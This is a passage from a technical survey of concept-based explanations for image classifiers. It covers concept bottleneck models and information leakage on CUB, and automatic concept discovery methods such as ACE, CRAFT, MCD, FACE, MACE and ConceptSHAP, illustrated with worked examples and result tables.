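Suppose a photograph shows only a crow's head but has the class-level label "black legs". During training, the concept predictor can reduce its error on this label only by recognising from the head that the bird is a crow. Any feature that identifies the species is enough to predict all 112 labels perfectly, so the model need not detect the concepts themselves. The label predictor then infers the species from the predicted concepts. The explanation would give black legs as a reason for classifying the bird as a crow, although the model predicted them by recognising a crow.

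With image-level labels, two crows can have different labels for the same concept, so the species alone no longer determines the concept labels. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, compared class-level and image-level labels using pictures of three playing cards, with poker hands as the classes and individual cards as the concepts. In the class-level version, every picture of a given hand showed the same three cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the labels did not distinguish them. Heatmaps showed that for most concepts the model did not rely mainly on the corresponding card, although its concept accuracy was 99.99%. When the cards varied within each class, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the right card for most concepts.

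Concepts that always occur together can cause the problem even when every label is correct, as in the card experiment. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the few cards that the class-level model located properly.

Furby and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern on chest X-rays. Models with class-level labels used much the same region for every concept, while models with image-level labels used more distinct regions. Even so, no concept had much more than 40% of its relevance inside the areas radiologists had outlined. The class-level versions also had far fewer images, at most 44,974 compared with more than 220,000, which may explain some of the difference.

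### Information leakage

Concept scores can also carry information beyond the concept they are named for, which researchers call information leakage. For example, if a model gives zebras about 0.95 for "striped" and tigers about 0.85, both count as striped, but the label predictor can distinguish them by this score alone.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that it happens even when the concept predictor is trained without class labels. In one experiment, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also discusses, a model has to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, such as whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. With yes-or-no answers, the model could classify those two digits correctly but would have to guess the other eight, for an accuracy of about 60%. Scores between 0 and 1 allowed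 much better predictions because they also reflect how closely other digits resemble a 4 or a 5.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage in terms of mutual information I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it and Y the class:

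- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the score reveals more about the class than the true label does;
- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the score reveals more about another concept than the true label does.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage with two linear classifiers that predict the class from the concepts least related to it. One uses the true concept labels and the other uses the model's concept scores. If the second classifier predicts the class better, that is a sign of leakage.

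A low leakage score does not make an explanation faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a variant called ECBM, which scores so low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. With class-level labels, a model that reproduces the labels exactly also has no leakage by either definition, even if it predicts every concept from the bird's head. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no doesn't help, since each species has its own combination of the 112 labels.

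### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' image-level labels for the 112 concepts, without the photographs, to estimate how well the concepts alone predict the species. The best classifier got 37.5% of the test birds right, compared with 0.5% for guessing and the 70% or more usually reported for concept bottleneck models.

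The audit doesn't treat 37.5% as the maximum accuracy, because more careful labels would presumably support a higher one. The existing labels contain individual workers' mistakes, and a yes-or-no mark omits shades and degrees that a network can detect in the photograph. The gap shows that the accuracy needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the concepts.

The researchers first tested whether the concept scores account for a model's own predictions by training a new linear classifier on the scores alone. They tested a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a concept embedding model (CEM), a 2022 variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers and computes the concept's score from that list.

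| Concept labels in training | Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CBM | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Class-level | CEM | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Image-level | CBM | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Image-level | CEM | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% |

With image-level labels, 15 points of the CEM's accuracy come from information that users can't see in the scores. The CBM's scores account for nearly all of its accuracy, which raises the question of how so much information about the species got into them.

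The audit's main finding is that it comes from outside the part that a concept names. In another series of models, the researchers varied how much of the image each feature could depend on and again predicted the species from the concept scores.

| Each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| a patch of 33×33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
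| a patch of 17×17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| a patch of 9×9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The drop from 72% to 43% brings the accuracy close to what the workers' labels support. But it probably overstates the role of irrelevant evidence, because a small patch also hides legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing, and the patch-based networks may differ from the full-image one in other ways. Saralajew and colleagues therefore don't offer these figures as an exact breakdown. They also found that joint training made the scores better at identifying species, raising accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

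Each feature of the 33-pixel model comes from a known patch of the image, so the researchers could check whether a concept's strongest response was near the right part of the bird. They counted responses within about 34 pixels of that part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part that the concept names | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
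| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the species. Image-level labels reduced this bias, but only slightly for tails and legs, which are small and often hard to see.

Finally, the researchers blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel model with class-level labels, where scores range from −1 to 1, the fall was 0.76 for concepts about the head but only 0.14 for other parts. In the CEM, where scores range from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.03, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases, and a user would not find out why from the concept scores. If the score for "brown wing" depends on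 the head, comparing two species' weights for that concept is also misleading, even though both species share it. The audit covers only one dataset and doesn't test how well corrections work.

### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A list is complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known. A list of animal concepts without "scales" is incomplete for reptiles, so a label predictor that can use only what the listed concepts express will classify them badly. When Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the concept list for CUB, the designs that limit task leakage lost the most accuracy.

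On this view leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and responds properly to corrections. Training can encourage this by also penalising the errors the model makes when all its concept scores are replaced with the true values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail on unusual data and help a model exploit accidental patterns, but regards the second problem as common to neural networks in general. Even without leakage, a model with an incomplete concept list would not fully explain its predictions.

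Saralajew and colleagues agree that CUB's list is incomplete and that extra accuracy is not always a defect, but they want to know where it comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The defence may satisfy someone who wants accurate predictions and working corrections from a CEM, but someone who wants to learn from the scores why the CEM chose a species still loses information. A longer concept list would reduce the need for leakage, but it requires more labels, which is one reason later bottleneck models get their labels from language and image models.

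### Marking regions in a fraction of the images

Even an image-level label doesn't tell the model where to look. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, add this information in their Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model. The model divides the image into 16×16 patches, scores every patch for each concept and averages these scores to get the concept score. Where a training image has a concept mask, training also rewards the model for doing three things:

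1. matching the average embedding of the region to the vector for its own concept more closely than to those for other concepts;
2. giving positive scores to patches inside the region and negative scores to patches outside it;
3. lowering the concept score more when the region is blurred than when a similar region elsewhere is.

New images need no masks. For CUB, nobody had to draw outlines either, because the dataset already marks each part's position with a point. Yan and colleagues put a square region around each point, small for an eye and larger for a wing. They used the image-level labels for all 312 attributes and varied the share of the 3,994 training images that had regions. A response counts as correctly located if the part's point lies in a 90×90-pixel window around the strongest response.

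| Training images with regions | Correctly located, all images with concept labels | Species accuracy | Correctly located, concept labels only where there are regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.8% | 86.2% | – |
| 5% | 81.7% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| 25% | 95.3% | 86.1% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 97.8% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 85.9% | 98.4% |

Regions on 200 photographs produced most of the improvement. On five other datasets, regions on 5% of the images produced between 69% and almost 100% of the improvement. Species accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to add regions. With concept labels on only 5% of the photographs, however, the average precision of the concept predictions on CUB fell from 32% to 23%.

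The window is generous, since it covers about 16% of the image and the strongest response can lie outside the part. The starting point of 17.8% is also unusually low. A fairer comparison is the best existing bottleneck model, which reached 56% by the same measure. The results also depend on the underlying network. Those in the table come from a large image encoder from a model trained on images with text. With a smaller encoder and regions on every image, 76% of responses were correctly located, but species accuracy was only 54%, compared with 67% for a plain linear classifier on the same encoder.

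A response in the right place may still depend on the rest of the image, because a patch's embedding in such an encoder can include information from other patches. Yan and colleagues tested this by covering either the named part or a similar area elsewhere on the bird. Without any training on regions, covering the part lowered the concept score more than covering the other area in 66% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Training with the first two rewards put 98% of responses in the right place, but the result of the covering test was almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding the third reward, for reacting to the blurred region, raised it to 96%. These models had regions marked on every training image, so it is unclear how well a model with regions on 5% of images would do on this stricter test.

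## Concepts discovered one class at a time, from 2019

TCAV users have to think of a concept before testing it, and developers of concept bottleneck models have to list the concepts before training. From 2019, researchers wrote programs that propose the concepts instead. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE searches the photographs of one class for pieces that recur, such as the tyres of police vans, and measures how much each kind of piece matters to the classifier's prediction of that class. It needs images sorted by class, but no concept labels.

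### ACE: recurring pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues explained Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, for 100 of its 1,000 classes. For each class they took six steps:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class.
2. Divide each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using a fast program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments tend to show objects, and small ones parts or textures. The 50 photographs give 7,250 segments.
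3. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, fill the space around it with grey, and compute its embedding.
4. Sort the embeddings into 25 clusters with k-means. This procedure assigns each embedding to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
5. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and discard clusters that come from too few photographs.
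6. Use the segments of each remaining cluster as the example images for TCAV, and compute a TCAV score for the class.

The fifth step removes clusters that are not typical of the class, such as a cluster of grass segments that look alike because they all come from a single photograph. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its cluster stays. The step keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, or from more than a quarter if the cluster also has more segments than there are photographs. It always keeps very large clusters. The sixth step then identifies which of the remaining clusters are important to the class rather than just common. The word "Police" on the van turned out to be important, while the asphalt did not.

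To test whether the clusters make sense to people, the researchers showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked which one did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. In another test, they had to tell four segments of one concept from four random segments of the same class, and succeeded 95.6% of the time. They agreed less on what to call the concept. When they described it in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. ACE's clean-up step helps it in these tests because it keeps only the segments nearest to each cluster's centre.

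In 1,000 new photographs, the five most important concepts were enough to restore about 80% of the network's original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network recognised more than 80% of these collages for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, so it can identify a zebra from pieces of striped skin without the animal's shape.

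One of the surprising results was that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Few people would have thought of testing "jersey" with TCAV, so automatic discovery has a clear advantage here.

ACE also has weaknesses. It sometimes returns several concepts that look the same to people, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network treats them differently. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both stripes and grass. A small segment surrounded by grey is unlike anything in the network's training data, so its embedding may partly reflect the grey.

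### Matrix factorisation in place of clustering

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations, 2020) and CRAFT replace the clusters with a factorisation, which allows one piece of an image to contain several concepts. Both methods put the embeddings of one class into a matrix A, with one row for each piece, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UW, with no negative numbers in U or W

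The rows of W are the concept vectors, and U contains the coefficients. This is the dictionary from the first section, written for many embeddings at once. The procedure is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

Suppose a network computes embeddings of three numbers, and four patches from zebra photographs give these rows:

| Patch | Row of A | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| flank | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
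| meadow | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| legs in tall grass | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| muzzle in grass | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the third number is the sum of the other two, so two concept vectors are enough. The flank has a zero in the second place and the meadow has one in the first, which suggests the vectors v₁ = (1, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 1, 1). The coefficients are then the first two numbers of each row. For the legs, 1×(1, 0, 1) + 2×(0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 3). In full:

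```
2 0 2       2 0
0 3 3   =   0 3   ×   1 0 1
1 2 3       1 2       0 1 1
1 1 2       1 1
```

A person looking at the patches with the highest coefficients would probably call the concepts "stripes" and "grass". K-means would have put the muzzle in only one cluster, whereas the factorisation gives it one unit of each concept.

Because no number is negative, concepts can only add to each other. A patch can't consist of "stripes" minus some "grass", which would be hard to interpret. The restriction also suits the many networks that use ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers in a layer to zero.

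Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and rarely factor exactly. The program starts with a guess, finds the best U for the current W, then the best W for that U, and repeats until the error stops falling. This finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one, and several solutions may fit equally well. If only the last two zebra patches were available, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 2) would fit them exactly, as "stripes" and "grass" do, but each would represent a mixture of stripes and grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues found that CRAFT's results varied little between runs, but they acknowledge that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique.

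ICE and CRAFT differ in what they treat as a piece of an image. ICE builds each row of A from one position in the grid of embeddings that a convolutional network computes. Fel, Picard and colleagues object that this makes concepts depend on location, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom may count as two concepts. CRAFT instead cuts rectangular patches from the photographs and enlarges them. This avoids ACE's grey filling, and many modern networks have seen such crops in training, but enlarging a patch still loses information about its size.

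### Earlier layers and Sobol importance in CRAFT

ACE and ICE require the user to choose a layer. Near the end of a network, the embeddings of images from one class become more alike, because the last layer has to separate the classes. Different concepts may then merge into one that nobody can interpret. CRAFT lets the user split such a concept. It selects the 10% of patches with the highest coefficients for the concept, computes their embeddings at an earlier layer, and factors those embeddings.

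To test this, the researchers showed people five patches, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. The 37 participants without training in the field answered correctly 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. The 36 machine learning experts were correct 70% and 75% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked whether a patch fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

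CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. The gradients behind that score are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies the coefficients by random numbers M₁, …, Mₖ between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how the logit Y changes. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance that remains on average when all the other multipliers are fixed:

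Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Suppose stripes contribute 6 to a zebra logit and legs contribute 2, so that Y = 6M₁ + 2M₂ plus a constant. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 6² to 2², so the Sobol indices are 36/40 = 0.9 for stripes and 4/40 = 0.1 for legs. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index changed the output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

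Comparing the index across classes does not show whether a concept raises or lowers each class's logit, or by how much. A variance is never negative, so a concept that lowers the zebra logit by 2 gets the same index as one that raises it by 2. Each index is also a share of the variance of one class's logit, so stripes with an index of 0.5 for both zebras and tigers may still add far more to one logit than to the other.

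### Whether CRAFT helps people predict a network

CRAFT's main human study uses a test from earlier research on heatmaps. Participants see images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predict the network's answers for new images. Their score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped. The three tasks involve a biased network that sorts huskies from wolves, one that classifies leaves by features most people don't know, and one that confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

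| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best heatmap for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT did better than ACE on every task. On huskies and wolves, participants shown full CRAFT explanations predicted 95.5% of the network's answers correctly in the last session, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. Much of CRAFT's lead over heatmaps came from showing where each concept appears in the image. When CRAFT showed only the concepts, it was only slightly ahead of the best heatmap on huskies and wolves, and slightly behind on leaves.

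No explanation helped people in the fox task, where the two classes look more alike than in any other task. People given CRAFT's explanations did worse than people given none. Heatmaps also failed, so the results are no reason to blame the separate analysis of each class. Nor do they show that two separate lists of concepts help people understand why a network confuses two classes.

### Concepts with several dimensions

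Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, calculate how much the part of an embedding that the concepts leave out contributes to the logit. They also define a concept as a subspace, which contains all linear combinations of one or more directions. "Fur", for example, may vary in both colour and length, which a single vector can't represent.

To find the subspaces, MCD expresses each embedding as a sum of as few other embeddings as possible and groups embeddings that appear in each other's sums. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of each group. The remainder is the part of the space orthogonal to all concepts. In the last layer, where f is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Vielhaben and colleagues call this the completeness relation.

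In a simple example, an embedding has four numbers, (2, 1, 3, 3). The first concept covers the first two, the second concept covers the third, and the remainder covers the fourth. The network's weights for "police van" are (2, 2, 1, 1).

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution | 2×2 + 1×2 = 6 | 3×1 = 3 | 3×1 = 3 |

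The logit is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12, plus a constant. This sum would be exact for any choice of concepts, even useless ones, because the remainder absorbs whatever they miss. MCD therefore also computes a completeness score, the share of the squared length of the weights that the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w_remainder|² / |w|²

Here η = 1 − 1/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. The score describes the class in general, but the remainder can matter more in a particular photograph. In the example, it supplies a quarter of the logit.

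Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes. To reach η = 0.5 for one version of ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class, while principal component analysis needed 147 single directions. They regard MCD's explanations as far more concise, but each MCD concept had 44 dimensions on average, so the 4.8 concepts used roughly 210 directions in total. A person also has to make sense of each of these multidimensional concepts from a few example pictures. The researchers count the 147 directions as ICE's result, but they did not test ICE's better-known NMF version.

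They also found that completeness depends heavily on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached η = 0.89 on a ResNet-50 with the original weights, but only 0.49 on the same architecture after an improved training procedure. A fixed number of concepts may therefore explain one network much more completely than another.

### Segments that people recognise

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept MCD's subspaces and completeness relation but returned to segments, as in ACE. Their method, HU-MCD, gets these segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on human-drawn outlines to separate the objects and parts in an image. No one has to label the images of the class, but the method relies on the human annotation used to train SAM.

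HU-MCD also avoids the grey filling. It passes the outline of the segment through the layers of the network along with the image, and ignores values that depend only on the area outside it. When the researchers used grey filling instead, the importance scores less accurately predicted the effect of removing concepts.

Forty-one people compared the three methods. They saw an image with one region highlighted and matched the region to one of five concepts from the same class, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. They also said which concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words.

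| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts that people could recognise | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognised, with a description unlike the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |

ACE's result is much lower than the 99% in its original test, probably because the tasks differ. An odd image can stand out even if several of a class's concepts resemble each other, but matching a region to one of five concepts is hard when two of them show nearly the same thing. The problem was even worse for MCD, since people recognised half of its concepts but often gave several of them the same description.

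The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports that HU-MCD found between 11 concepts (airliner) and 20 (police van) per class. Their completeness ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, so between a fifth and a third of the weights lay outside the concepts. SAM's segments also limit what the method can find. Choi and Lim, who developed the competing method ConceptScope, note that HU-MCD finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. A method that relies on object outlines may not find "striped" as a concept separate from the zebra.

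### FACE: agreement with the classifier's predictions

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, dealt with the remainder in another way. FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) chooses the factors so that what they leave out has little effect on the predictions. It minimises

½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the usual error in the embeddings. In the second, p and q are the probabilities that the classifier computes from the real embeddings and from UW, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

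An error in the embedding is a poor guide to an error in the prediction. For example, suppose an embedding is (4, 1), the zebra logit is four times the second number, and the tiger logit is always 3. The zebra logit is then 4, so the network predicts "zebra".

| Rebuilt embedding | ½ squared error | Zebra logit | Tiger logit | KL | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 0.125 | 2 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
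| (3, 1) | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary NMF scores the first version higher because it is closer to the original, although it changes the network's prediction from zebra to tiger. FACE scores the second higher. The divergence covers the probabilities of all classes, so reducing it also helps preserve those of the other classes. This is useful for comparing classes, even though the concepts still come from the images of one class.

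Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and four attributes from CelebA, a collection of faces. Each method found 25 concepts per class. The deletion score is high if the network's accuracy falls quickly when the most important concepts are removed. These are the results for the network ResNet-34:

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
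|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| KL divergence, COCO | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| KL divergence, CelebA | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| Deletion score, ImageNet (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Deletion score, COCO | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| Deletion score, CelebA | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

The clearest evidence of a problem with plain factorisation comes from the COCO class "train". The network classified all the test images correctly from their original embeddings, but only 40% of them from CRAFT's reconstructed embeddings. With FACE's reconstructions, it again classified all of them correctly.

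FACE's lower divergence is partly expected, since FACE minimises that quantity and the other methods don't. The deletion scores are more independent evidence, but the researchers chose λ separately for each dataset, and the best values were 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO and 100,000 for CelebA. They also used only correctly classified images, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes such as the astronaut classified as a shovel. Pinsker's inequality limits the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities to √(2·KL). For a divergence of 0.22, the limit is 0.66 out of a possible 2, so the predictions can still shift noticeably.

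No user study has yet tested FACE's concepts, and greater faithfulness may make them harder to understand. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's main concept was the hair, while FACE's was features of the face. If the network does use the face to classify hair colour, a developer would want to know, but might at first mistake the explanation for an error.

### A separate page for every class

All these methods can explain a thousand classes by repeating the procedure for each one. The LENS website, which accompanies the 2023 work on unifying concept extraction by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, gives every ImageNet class its own page of concepts for a ResNet-50, with example patches for each concept. A reader can see on one page which concepts the network uses to recognise zebras, but has to compare the pictures on two pages by eye to learn how it distinguishes zebras from tigers.

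Concepts with the same number in different classes need not be related. K-means and NMF return concepts in an arbitrary order that depends on the starting guess. If the concepts are then sorted by importance, concept 3 for zebras and concept 3 for tigers have in common only that each ranked third for its own class. Even if both look like stripes, they are separate vectors, as are the wheel concepts for school buses and taxis. Their coefficients can't be compared either, because doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients leaves the product UW unchanged.

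### Matching concepts between classes

One remedy is to look for similar concepts afterwards. ConceptExplainer, an interactive tool for exploring a network's concepts, clusters the concepts of different classes, so the stripes of zebras and tigers can end up in one group. The concept vectors must come from the same layer, and someone has to decide how similar two vectors must be to count as one concept.

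It is hard to tell from cosine similarity whether two concepts are the same. Vectors without negative numbers always have a cosine of at least 0, so unrelated concepts can seem alike. In the small factorisation above, "stripes" (1, 0, 1) and "grass" (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. A low cosine doesn't prove that two concepts differ, either. Ramaswamy and colleagues' two TCAV vectors for "sofa" pointed in almost unrelated directions, although those vectors came from linear classifiers and not from clusters or factorisations. A cluster of similar vectors also has no importance score of its own, since each member has a score only for its own class.

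As a different remedy, *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) computes the concepts of every class on every image. The method, whose name stands for Model Agnostic Concept Extractor, attaches small trainable modules to a finished network. For each class, the modules learn ten concepts, each with a map of where it appears and a relevance score. Training makes the scores add up to a number from which the class's probability is computed, and makes the representations of the same concept more similar across images of the class.

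Given a photograph of a fox, MACE can show which German shepherd concepts it contains. The ears had positive relevance, which helps explain why the network gave that class some probability. On a photograph of a zebra, the "stripes" concept of the tiger class responded to the zebra's stripes. Heatmaps often can't explain why a second class received some probability, since those for the two most likely classes tend to highlight the same animal.

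The tiger's stripes and the zebra's stripes are still two concepts, however, with no link between them. MACE's clean-up rules may also remove concepts that classes share. MACE discards a concept if more than five of the ten images where its relevance is highest belong to other classes, or if it has positive relevance for more than half of all test images. If zebras show the tiger's stripes more strongly than tigers do, MACE removes the concept from the tiger's list. With photographs of places, the rules left only two or three useful concepts per class.

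Kumar and colleagues tested MACE on ten classes at a time. In a survey of 41 people, 48% of votes went to its explanations and 41% to those of the best heatmap method, but the survey didn't measure whether either helped people predict the network's output. MACE needs separate modules for each class, and the number of concepts it must compute for each photograph grows with the number of classes.

If f is linear, a simpler comparison needs no matching, because the importance w·v can combine a concept vector from one class with the weights of another. A user who finds the vector for jerseys in basketball photographs can also calculate its importance to "volleyball". If jerseys raise both logits equally, they don't help the network distinguish the two sports. But a dictionary built from basketball photographs may have no vector for a volleyball net, so the comparison covers only what basketball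 photographs contain. It also requires the dictionary to preserve the volleyball logit, which plain NMF is not designed to do.

### When one class is enough

Many questions about a classifier concern a single class. A hospital may want to know how its network recognises melanoma, or a developer may have received complaints about one product category. Per-class analysis can answer such questions with little data and computing. ACE used 50 photographs per class, and FACE took less than a minute per dataset on one ordinary graphics card. CRAFT, however, needs enough images of the class for the factorisation to work, which may be a problem for rare diseases.

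Bhusal and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class and found that faithfulness scores for ImageNet and COCO rose steeply up to about 25, then levelled off. A single dictionary of a few hundred vectors for all of ImageNet could not give each class 25 of its own, although related classes could share some. Separate dictionaries can also differ in size to suit each class. HU-MCD, for example, has 20 concepts for police vans and 11 for airliners.

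One of the concepts HU-MCD found for the tailed frog class was human hands, presumably because people often hold these small frogs up to the camera. A developer auditing the classifier can measure how much the hands add to the frog logit and collect photographs of tailed frogs with no hands in view.

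## One set of concepts for all classes, from 2019

In 2019, the year ACE appeared, Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts in the images of all classes together. Newer methods also analyse all classes together, using sparse autoencoders to learn thousands of concepts.

### Completeness

A list of important concepts can still leave out most of what a network uses. As an extreme case, Yeh and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts is present and 0 if the number is even. Someone who knows about every concept except one can only guess the output. ConceptSHAP therefore scores the whole set of concepts by how well the network can classify images from the concepts alone:

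1. For each patch of an image, take the dot product of its embedding with every concept vector, and set values below a threshold to zero.
2. Train a small network to turn these concept scores back into embeddings.
3. Pass the rebuilt embeddings through f, the rest of the original network, and count how often it predicts the correct class.

The completeness score compares the result with the network's normal accuracy, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

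completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (normal accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose the four-class network is normally right 90% of the time, and 77% of the time when it uses only the concepts. Guessing would give 25%, so the completeness is (77 − 25)/(90 − 25) = 0.8. MCD also has a completeness score, but it measures the share of a class's weights that the concepts cover.

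This score counts correct predictions, so it doesn't measure whether the concepts reproduce the network's mistakes. The small network in the second step has 500 hidden units, and Kumar and Ahuja warn that even random concepts can seem faithful when the surrogate is this complex.

### How ConceptSHAP finds concepts and divides the credit

ConceptSHAP adjusts all its concept vectors together to maximise the sum of three terms:

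- the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class when it sees only the concepts;
- λ₁ times the average dot product between each concept vector and the patches closest to it, so that these patches resemble each other;
- −λ₂ times the average dot product between different concept vectors, so that the vectors don't duplicate each other.

The calculation needs class labels for the term that contains the correct class, but no concept labels. Users have to choose the number of concepts and the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

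The method then divides the completeness score among the concepts with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises completeness when one adds the concepts one at a time, over all possible orders. For m concepts, the value of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where η is the completeness and the sum covers every set S of the other concepts.

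Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.5, wheels alone 0.4, and both together 0.8. Stripes add 0.5 if they come first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if they come second, so their value is the average, 0.45. Wheels add 0.4 or 0.3, which gives 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Two interchangeable concepts always get equal values, and a concept that never changes the completeness gets zero. The number of sets doubles with every additional concept, so the exact calculation is practical only for short lists.

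ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept matters to zebras by repeating the calculation with the accuracy on zebra images alone. The average of these class values, weighted by the number of images in each class, is the overall value. A concept can also get a positive value because its absence helps the network recognise a class. If the lack of wheels helps it recognise zebras, wheels get a positive value for zebras, even though their presence lowers the zebra logit. Readers can therefore use these values to see which concepts matter to two classes, but not whether each concept counts for or against a class.

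### Fifteen shapes and fifty animals

To test ConceptSHAP on a problem with known concepts, Yeh and colleagues generated images with up to 15 kinds of shapes in random colours. A network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no answers about each image, all of which depended only on the first five kinds. A good method should therefore return only those five.

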